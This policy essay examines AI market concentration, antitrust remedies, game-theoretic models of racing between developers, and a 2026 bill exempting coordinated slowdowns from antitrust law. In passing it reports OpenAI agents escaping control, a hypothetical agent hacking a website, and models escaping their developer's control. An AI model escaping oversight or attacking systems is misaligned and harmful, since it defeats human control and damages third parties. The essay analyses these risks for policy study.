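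Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the industry's structure changes slowly even though models improve every few months. That claim has held up well for chips and cloud computing, where the same companies still lead, but less well for models. Sitaraman's later *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, surprised the American giants. Barnett cites estimates that put DeepSeek's full costs nearer $500 million than the few million first reported, so entry was easier than expected but still expensive.

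They think lawsuits alone would not be enough. A case can take years and usually deals with one company at a time, and the businesses best placed to sue often depend on the company they would be suing. The Supreme Court has also made such cases hard to win. A plaintiff who accuses a company of selling below cost to destroy a rival must show that the company could later recover its losses. In another case, internet providers sued AT&T, alleging that it charged them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Court ruled against them because AT&T had no duty to sell to them at all.

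Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance. Early on, regulators know too little about a technology to act with confidence, but by the time they understand it, the industry may be powerful enough to stop them. Safety advocates use similar reasoning when they ask for tests before a model's release. Both approaches face the objection that they regulate harms that have not happened.

### Separation and equal treatment

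The AT&T problem could easily arise in AI. Suppose a cloud company spends $4 on the computing for 1,000 chatbot answers and charges an independent developer $6 for the same computing. Each company also has $2 in other costs. The developer has to charge $8 to break even, but the cloud company has to charge only $6 for its own chatbot. If the cloud company charges users $7, it makes $1, and the developer would lose $1 by matching that price, even if it is just as efficient.

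A non-discrimination rule would make the cloud company charge its own chatbot division the same published price it charges everyone else. The division would then pay $6 and record a loss of $1, but the parent company would still make $1 because it would be paying itself. To stop this, a regulator would have to check that the division covered its costs, which means years of arguments over accounts. Customers might also be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

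Narechania and Sitaraman therefore see non-discrimination as a second-best answer to favoritism and prefer structural separation, which bars a company at one level of the supply chain from owning or running a business at another. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, stopped railroads from carrying commodities produced by companies in which they had a stake. Such a rule is easier to enforce because a regulator only needs to know who owns what. In the chatbot example, the chatbot's new owner would really pay $6 for computing.

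But separation could make the chatbot more expensive. Both developers would need $8 to break even, so the $7 price would disappear. Users would gain only if the cloud companies then competed harder. If the price of computing fell to $4.50, developers could break even at $6.50. A separated cloud company could also turn customers away or charge prohibitive prices, so Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with duties to serve everyone equally, and sometimes with regulated prices.

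Separation, equal access and regulated prices are tools from the law of networks, platforms and utilities. One of that law's traditional aims is to avoid "destructive competition," and the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out for forty years in pursuit of that aim. Separation and equal access are meant to let newcomers in, but regulated prices need more caution. If three large cloud companies must publish their prices, they may find it easier to match one another instead of competing.

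Narechania and Sitaraman would separate some levels of the AI industry but leave chips and cloud computing together for now, because specialized chips may work better when one company designs them along with its data centers. They suggest requiring chip companies to treat customers equally while chips are scarce. They also warn that subsidies, such as the $52.7 billion Congress committed to semiconductors in 2022, can strengthen the leading companies unless officials consider competition when choosing whom to fund. Their other proposals include interoperability, public cloud services and cooperatives, such as a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own together.

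### What separation would have meant for Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed about $13 billion. In return, Barnett reports, it received a share of OpenAI's profits and access to its technology, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud. A separation rule would have let Microsoft rent computers to OpenAI but not take a stake in the company or a share of its profits. The rule would also have made Microsoft choose between running a cloud and developing its own models.

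A ban would mainly have hurt OpenAI's funding. Barnett argues that venture capitalists might not have risked so much on a company with little revenue, and that without Microsoft, OpenAI might still be a relatively unknown startup. His figures give this some support, since Microsoft was the only investor in OpenAI's $10 billion round in 2023. But the rounds in 2024 and 2025 had 15 and 16 investors. A ban in 2019 could well have delayed ChatGPT, but one today would probably do OpenAI much less harm.

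Google would be harder to separate because it trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centers. But a rule that exempted Google by restricting only partnerships could make concentration worse. Barnett warns that if regulators disrupt these partnerships, only the large platforms will be able to afford to develop models. A rule that covered Gemini as well as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would avoid this problem, but would be a much bigger legal and political undertaking.

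Separation would also need a clear definition of a cloud company, which would make it harder to administer than the railroad example suggests. Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, but Narechania and Sitaraman note that it also offers cloud computing, and Barnett lists it among the companies with their own models. A strict rule might force it to give up either its cloud business or its models. If the law exempted computing that a developer used itself, regulators would have to watch for developers that rented out their spare capacity.

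### The Open Markets Institute and AI Now

The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly think tank, has a broader plan to use competition policy to keep AI open. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) sets out the plan and identifies computing power and data as two of the main points of concentration. The institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* links concentrated power to surveillance, damage to journalism, job losses and private control of public infrastructure. The institute also favors cooperation between competition authorities, and in its comment on the US AI Action Plan welcomed the 2024 joint statement by American, British and European agencies.

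The AI Now Institute called for "structural reforms to Big Tech" in the title of an April 2023 paper on antitrust. Barnett cites the paper among works arguing that large platforms can extend their dominance into AI. The institute also calls for rules that competition law cannot provide in its work on hiring and policing.

### Using the laws that already exist

Khan argued as FTC chair that existing law had no exemption for AI companies, so regulators could act without waiting for Congress. The FTC can challenge unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices toward consumers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

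This approach spares small companies from having to file safety plans or hire auditors before launching a product. But the broad wording makes it hard to know in advance what is legal, and large companies can more easily afford legal advice.

In 2026 the FTC, now under Andrew Ferguson, began to test the consumer-protection half of Khan's argument. On September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating the dangers AI may pose to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The investigation had begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) and covered the evaluator METR as well as OpenAI and Anthropic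 (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026).

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, along with privacy policies and marketing materials. This combination makes sense for a deception case because investigators can compare what a company knew about its models with what it told customers. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively," according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

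Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Existing law can therefore pressure a frontier developer before any case reaches court.

Consumer-protection law may not reach every harm. If an AI agent hacks a website, the site's owner may never have been the developer's customer or seen its advertising, so a deception case would do little for that owner. A consumer-protection case also doesn't address who owns the cloud, so even a complete victory for the FTC could leave the industry as concentrated as before.

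Such broad powers also give officials wide discretion over whom to pursue. Ferguson helps lead President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC said it had also sought testimony from people at other AI companies but did not name them. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer agencies to courts partly because agencies respond more to politics and public opinion, but a company that has quarreled with the president may see this as a drawback.

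### How market power could make AI less safe

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that market structure also affects safety. In their example, a company dominates software for diagnosing cancer because it controls the data. Hospitals have no alternative, so the company has less reason to pay for better accuracy. If most applications depend on one or two models, a single flaw can spread to all of them. Large companies can also use their wealth to lobby against rules that would make them fix such problems.

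A dominant company may become too important to restrain. Suppose half of a country's hospitals rely on one model, and a regulator discovers that the model might be dangerous. Suspending it would immediately disrupt care, while the danger is uncertain, so the regulator would be tempted to wait. If hospitals could quickly switch to another model, the regulator could act sooner.

The argument is strongest for faults that customers can detect and care about. A hospital has good reason to leave a supplier whose software misses tumors, but much less reason to check whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even for present harms such as algorithmic bias, Narechania and Sitaraman do not promise that competition would be a cure, and they want it to complement direct rules on bias and privacy.

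### The charge of "pre-crime"

Barnett compares competition authorities to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He thinks partnerships between cloud companies and model developers are mostly an efficient division of labor, because the cloud companies have money and computers and the developers have expertise. Between 2019 and 2025, 13 large technology companies invested in about 650 AI companies, most of which made tools or applications. A broad separation rule could cut off some of that investment.

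He also draws on an older argument that a monopolist often gains nothing by taking over the next level of a supply chain. In the chatbot example, the cloud company makes $2 when it sells computing to the independent developer, but $1 when it wins the same user with its own $7 chatbot. Undercutting the developer therefore reduces the cloud company's profit, unless it drives the developer out and allows a higher price later, or removes a threat to the cloud company's main business.

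Barnett accepts that this can happen. In a case that began in the 1990s, the US government argued that Microsoft had blocked the Netscape browser because it could have weakened Windows. But he sees little sign of similar exclusion in AI, since OpenAI has made deals with Apple, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google despite its ties to Microsoft.

This objection is strong against the claim that Microsoft controls OpenAI, but weaker against early scrutiny. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership, so their attention may have helped to loosen it. American merger law also relies on prediction, since it prohibits deals that may substantially lessen competition, and rejecting every such prediction as "pre-crime" would rule out most merger control.

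Barnett's history of digital markets is also less reassuring than it seems, because the phone market stayed concentrated after its leaders changed. He points out that Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable and then lost the market to the iPhone and Android, but Narechania and Sitaraman note that Apple's and Google's operating systems are now the only viable choices.

His demand for a realistic alternative is harder to answer. Anyone who wants to ban cloud companies from funding developers has to explain who else would provide the money, and how soon. An equal-treatment rule for cloud companies would be a safer first step because it would leave that funding in place. It would also be easier to repeal if it proved unnecessary than a breakup would be to reverse.

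## Would more competition make AI less safe?

Antimonopoly lawyers want more companies to be able to challenge the leading AI developers. Many safety advocates fear that this would make a catastrophe more likely, because a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to cut its safety work. This is the deepest disagreement between the two camps because it is about whether more competition among leading developers is desirable at all.

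### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this fear into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which can be anything from 0 to µ with equal probability. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

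A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team gains seε/µ. But its AI would also be slightly more dangerous if it was going to win anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

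s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's recklessness causes harm only if that team wins. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, but reducing safety still improves its position in the race by as much as before.

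Knowledge makes things worse. The same values of µ and e give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If every team's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

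But adding teams does not always increase the danger. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. The more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

### Safety as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare the collective action problem among AI developers to a price war. Companies in a price war would also be better off if they all stopped, but customers benefit from the low prices, so antitrust law protects the rivalry. A race to cut safety, however, can harm people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues therefore want companies to cooperate on safety while still competing in research and development. They think cooperation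 is more likely if companies trust one another, gain a lot from it, lose little when a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and would all suffer badly if everyone cheated. Trust, at least, is presumably harder to build among ten companies than among three.

A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. In the model, when there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them too, so they may as well try to win.

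In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a company accused of regulatory capture may ask for regulation because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why Altman asked for licensing in 2023 even if he had no plan to keep out startups, although the model cannot show which motive he had.

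*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company could reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. The model starts with three racing developers that have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one of them almost stops its capability research, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57%. If all three do so, it falls to 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the differences between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

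### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The result in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on four questionable assumptions: one team wins decisively, precautions slow a team down, teams face no legal liability, and no customers care about safety.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies might keep trying to stay ahead of one another with no finishing line, and that late entrants to a market often do better than the first. A smaller prize for winning also makes the race safer in Gan's model. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. If speed has no effect on who gets the prize, the risk is 12%.

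Rivals may even restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can respond to each other's progress and earn profits throughout the race, which a disaster would end for both. They race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that rivals deploy early however large the catastrophe would be, because they see coming second as intolerable. Whether rivals hold back therefore depends largely on how bad it is to lose.

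Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with the earlier model about the effect of secrecy, which they argue makes restraint harder. In a long race, a company that can hide its progress may build a large lead before its rival reacts. Their model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies watch one another and can change course, and it supports the case for laws that make developers disclose what their unreleased models can do.

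Safety work does not always slow a company down, since an AI system that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. In the first model, a higher µ means that a team gains less by cutting corners. At µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's take full precautions, although five teams still run a 60% risk. But better safety research can encourage developers to go faster. Gan finds that making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old pace. Because they speed up in response, the risk falls only to 66%.

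Liability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose the team that caused a disaster had to pay a fine equal to the value of winning. With µ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk would fall from 80% to 30% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two. But as Askell and colleagues point out, a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

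Competition among an AI developer's customers can be good for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) studies companies that build competing products on one developer's model and lose money when it makes mistakes. Competition leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because fewer mistakes mean lower costs and a larger share of the market. The developer may still spend too little, since it receives only part of the benefit. The analysis covers mistakes such as bad advice and toxic language, but not catastrophic risk.

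That limit matters because customers mostly cannot judge catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with medicines, where approval rules, liability and cautious buyers penalize companies that neglect safety. Drug companies race too, but these pressures keep them from competing by steadily lowering their safety standards.

### The antimonopoly replies

Antimonopoly lawyers can answer that the AI race is already among a few giants, so keeping startups out would not end it. The safety models partly support them. Two teams still run a 50% risk in the worked example, and in Gan's model the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Halving the prize lowers the risk slightly more than removing one of three developers. This suggests that antimonopoly rules could improve safety if they reduce what the winner can take from everyone else.

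Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that a few large companies chasing a winner-take-all market have reason to test too little and report too few risks. Many of them work at the AI company Martian, and they favor sending each question to the specialized model that suits it best.

Safety advocates can reply that every additional rival still adds to the danger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the rest so they have room to work on both safety and capability. From an antimonopoly point of view, that would be deliberate entrenchment. It would also require the government to trust the companies it had protected.

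Askell and colleagues concede in a footnote that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop AI responsibly, though it would still have some. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly warns that protected companies may take excessive risks, but calls the evidence mixed. *Racing to the Precipice* cannot settle whether a monopolist would be careful, because in its model precautions only slow a team down. A team without rivals would therefore take every precaution, whereas a real monopolist could save money by skipping some.

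Safety advocates answer that a monopolist could at least delay a release for six months without losing customers to a competitor, and that it would suffer from a catastrophe like everybody else. This is a good reply on speed, but it doesn't give the monopolist a reason to spend the six months on safety.

Another antimonopoly argument is that dependence on one model creates a single point of failure. Suppose every model has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If all hospitals use the same one, there is a 1% chance that they all lose it. If they divide evenly among four models that fail independently, there is about a 4% chance that some hospitals lose theirs, but almost no chance that all do. The average number of affected hospitals is the same, but a health system can cope much better when only a quarter of its hospitals are affected, because the others can take patients.

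Now suppose the failure is a model that escapes its developer's control and does irreversible damage. A single escape would be a disaster, so having four models instead of one raises the chance of disaster from 1% to about 4%. Diversity therefore protects against failures that harm only a model's own users, but it may increase the risk of failures that harm everyone.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the second point, warning that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programs could not afford to train a frontier model today, so high costs currently limit this danger. Diversity also protects hospitals less than the example suggests, because developers use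 similar data and methods, so their models may share the same flaw.

Finally, having several independent developers lets regulators compare them. If one developer says that a safety test takes six months, the regulator can reject that claim when a rival completes the same test in six weeks. With only one developer, the regulator would have nobody else to ask. Developers can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 trial. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects such testing to catch problems that a company would miss in its own work. This is a strong argument against having a single developer, but a regulator could make the comparison with three companies almost as well as with ten.

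### How companies behave under pressure

There is little direct evidence on whether competition makes AI companies less careful. The 2025 safety report noted a lack of studies on safety spending in the AI market and relied on examples from other industries, such as early airlines that sometimes cut corners on safety when profits were thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) added that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It also found limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

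*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

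The main predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. People also tended to do so when they were behind, though the statistical support for this was weaker. These results fit the idea of a race to the bottom, but everyone faced exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether more rivals make people less careful.

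More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition by the summer of 2026 saying that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories know the industry well, but blaming competition also excuses their employers for not slowing down.

Yet competition does not always push companies to train or release models as fast as they can. Altman said that the escape of OpenAI's agents in July had forced the company to pause its model training. When Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit old security flaws in widely used software, it had not released the model.

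These cases are weak evidence of how the companies would have acted with fewer rivals. OpenAI paused after a serious breach, when even a company under heavy pressure might stop. Companies may delay a release because the model is expensive to run or unfinished, as well as out of caution, and they are more likely to announce a delay than a skipped test. A better study would compare how long each company tested its models before and after a rival's major release. Even that would measure the effect of close competition more than the effect of the number of competitors, which hardly changed at the frontier in 2025 and 2026.

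## Should competing AI companies be allowed to agree to slow down?

If competition makes AI developers hurry, the simplest remedy would be for the leading companies to agree to slow down. Such an agreement could be illegal under American antitrust law, and in 2026 companies, senators and competition officials argued over whether to change the law.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract or "conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only a few kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se". These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the court does not ask why the companies made it or whether it did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of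 reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A pause looks a lot like a limit on output. If four carmakers agreed to sell no new models for a year, they would very likely lose in court, and AI developers who agreed to stop training new models would be doing much the same thing. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that whatever makes a pause effective also makes it legally riskier. The companies need firm commitments, a way to check on one another and a penalty for cheating, and a plaintiff would use all of these to prove that an agreement existed.

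A company that pauses on its own does not break section 1, which covers only agreements. In an earlier paper, Felstead examined a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself, but considerable if the companies sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. A pause required by law would not raise an antitrust problem.

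Safety is a poor defense for an agreement to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had decided in favor of competition, so a company may argue that its agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is unsafe. Developers who said they had paused because racing was dangerous would be making the argument the Court rejected. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product, but a company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on that.

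A sympathetic federal administration could not remove the antitrust risk either, because state attorneys general could still sue and private plaintiffs could claim three times their losses.

### When companies used safety standards against rivals

Courts have good reason to distrust competitors who say they are acting for safety. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, had a new version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the committee's chairman arranged for someone to ask the society about time delays, then helped write a reply that cast doubt on the safety of such delays. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage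 customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that hold electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes in its model electrical code, which many states adopted as law. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by four votes. The companies said that plastic was a fire hazard and that they were only trying to influence the law, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law, because the association was a private body and some of its voting members had money at stake.

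AI companies can therefore legally lobby Congress together for a strict safety law, even one that would hurt their rivals, but they take a legal risk if they seek the same result through a private body. If the leading developers set up a council to manage a slowdown, and it declared the release of open-weight models unsafe, some members might sincerely believe this, but every member that sold access to a closed model would profit.

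The two cases show that antitrust law can catch companies that abuse safety standards, which is an argument against a broad exemption. They are too few to show how often such abuse happens.

### How a security bill became a fight over a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. The institute said the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front.

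Congress was already considering an antitrust exemption for AI companies, mainly as a defense against foreign spying. On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted one as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Senate held it for possible later consideration (Congressional Record, 2026). Representative Bob Latta offered a similar amendment in the House (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

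On July 23, Schiff and Banks introduced the exemption as a separate bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it as a response to Chinese espionage, especially distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. A one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), notes that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

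The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came five days later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing.

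Amodei's September essay went further by calling for a slowdown and suggesting that the largest companies be allowed to coordinate it. The outside evaluators he wanted inside each company could also have checked whether rivals were keeping their word. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, which made a joint slowdown seem realistic, and the exemption became much more controversial.

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned why they were asking for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits themselves. A company that feared a race could consistently want both an agreement now and a law later. But the exemption could be worth a lot of money even if the law never passed, so Ferguson had reason to be suspicious.

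*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, September 21, 2026) reports on a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and praising a rival's essay in public is weak evidence of one. Courts do not treat similar behavior alone as a conspiracy, and companies are allowed to campaign together to change the law. The plaintiffs will also have to show that subscribers got products that were worse or came later than they otherwise would have. Even if the case fails, it supports the companies' complaint that merely discussing a slowdown carries legal risk.

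The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration then dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their businesses from competitors.

An agreement among the leading AI companies to slow down would protect them from newcomers only if they could make the newcomers slow down too. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped training larger models for six months, a smaller developer outside the agreement could use that time to catch up. Customers might suffer from the lack of competition among the leaders, but the leaders would be easier to challenge. The leaders would therefore have a strong motive to hold newcomers back, for example by persuading cloud companies not to rent them enough computing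 power, since the leaders' own restraint would achieve little if someone else carried on.

### What each company wanted

Google is the only leading AI developer that the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill named as a supporter. In its statement in the press release, Google welcomed the chance to share threat intelligence and work together on standards and benchmarks, but did not mention a slowdown.

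In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators only for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation the law already allowed. By September 2026, its chief executive wanted the largest companies to be free to coordinate a slowdown.

OpenAI's charter has long included a limited promise to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that keeping this promise could break section 1, because the other company would presumably have to agree to the help. Altman's and Musk's support for Amodei's call was less specific. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter, but this did not commit the company to anything.

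### What the bill would allow

Sharing information about a threat is different from agreeing to limit development. If Google tells Anthropic which accounts are copying its model, both companies can block those accounts and still compete as hard as before, whereas an agreement to release nothing new until March would make their customers wait.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation between AI companies. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed risk, such as theft of a model by China, help with biological weapons, or loss of control over an AI system. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce one of these risks. The press release says little about the second kind, which is by far the more controversial.

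In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an "insubstantial part" of an action could serve any other purpose.

That test is sensible for shared information but hard to apply to a slowdown. Suppose four developers are each about to spend $10 billion training a new model, mainly to keep up with one another. If they all wait six months, none of them loses customers to the others, and at an interest rate of 10% each saves $500 million in financing costs. They may also have time to fix a serious safety problem. A judge would have to decide whether the $500 million was an insubstantial part of their reason for agreeing, and might not be able to tell from the companies' emails.

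The safeguards on slowdowns are weaker than the sponsors' summaries suggest. The bill's protection for sharing explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolization and boycotts, but its protection for slowdowns has no such exclusion. Companies that used a slowdown to fix prices would probably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway. The omission matters more for boycotts, because developers might claim a safety reason for cutting off a startup that refused to slow down.

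Companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before starting, but they would not need permission. The agreement could last indefinitely. The notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn of the agreement. If the companies had proved their good faith and purpose, the attorney general could get a court to stop the agreement only by showing that it was likely to increase the overall danger from AI, not just that it harmed competition.

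The July 13 amendment was slightly narrower, protecting companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. Ten days later, the bill protected the agreement itself.

The prospects for an antitrust exemption are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. By the end of September, broader bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled in the Senate (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). AIP's bill tracker lists no action on the separate Senate bill after its introduction (AIP, 2026, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*). It lists none on the House version either, although that version has nine co-sponsors from both parties.

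### The case for an exemption

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors on it, argues that fear of antitrust law is already stopping useful work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, exists partly to help its members share safety information. Yet its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model may need to wait for a lawyer's permission before contacting anyone.

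This is strong evidence that companies are cautious, but weaker evidence that the law forbids what they want to do. Lawyers tend to advise against anything uncertain, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse for not helping a competitor. Just Security accepts that rivalry may also discourage cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, although they used only models that were already public.

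Just Security also gives two examples of a useful delay. Companies might want to let the government examine a model for longer than the 30 days in its voluntary program, but each would fear falling behind if it waited alone. They might also agree to offer powerful new models only to trusted customers at first, so that foreign developers could not quickly copy them. Restricting one model would achieve little if a rival's equally capable model were available to everyone.

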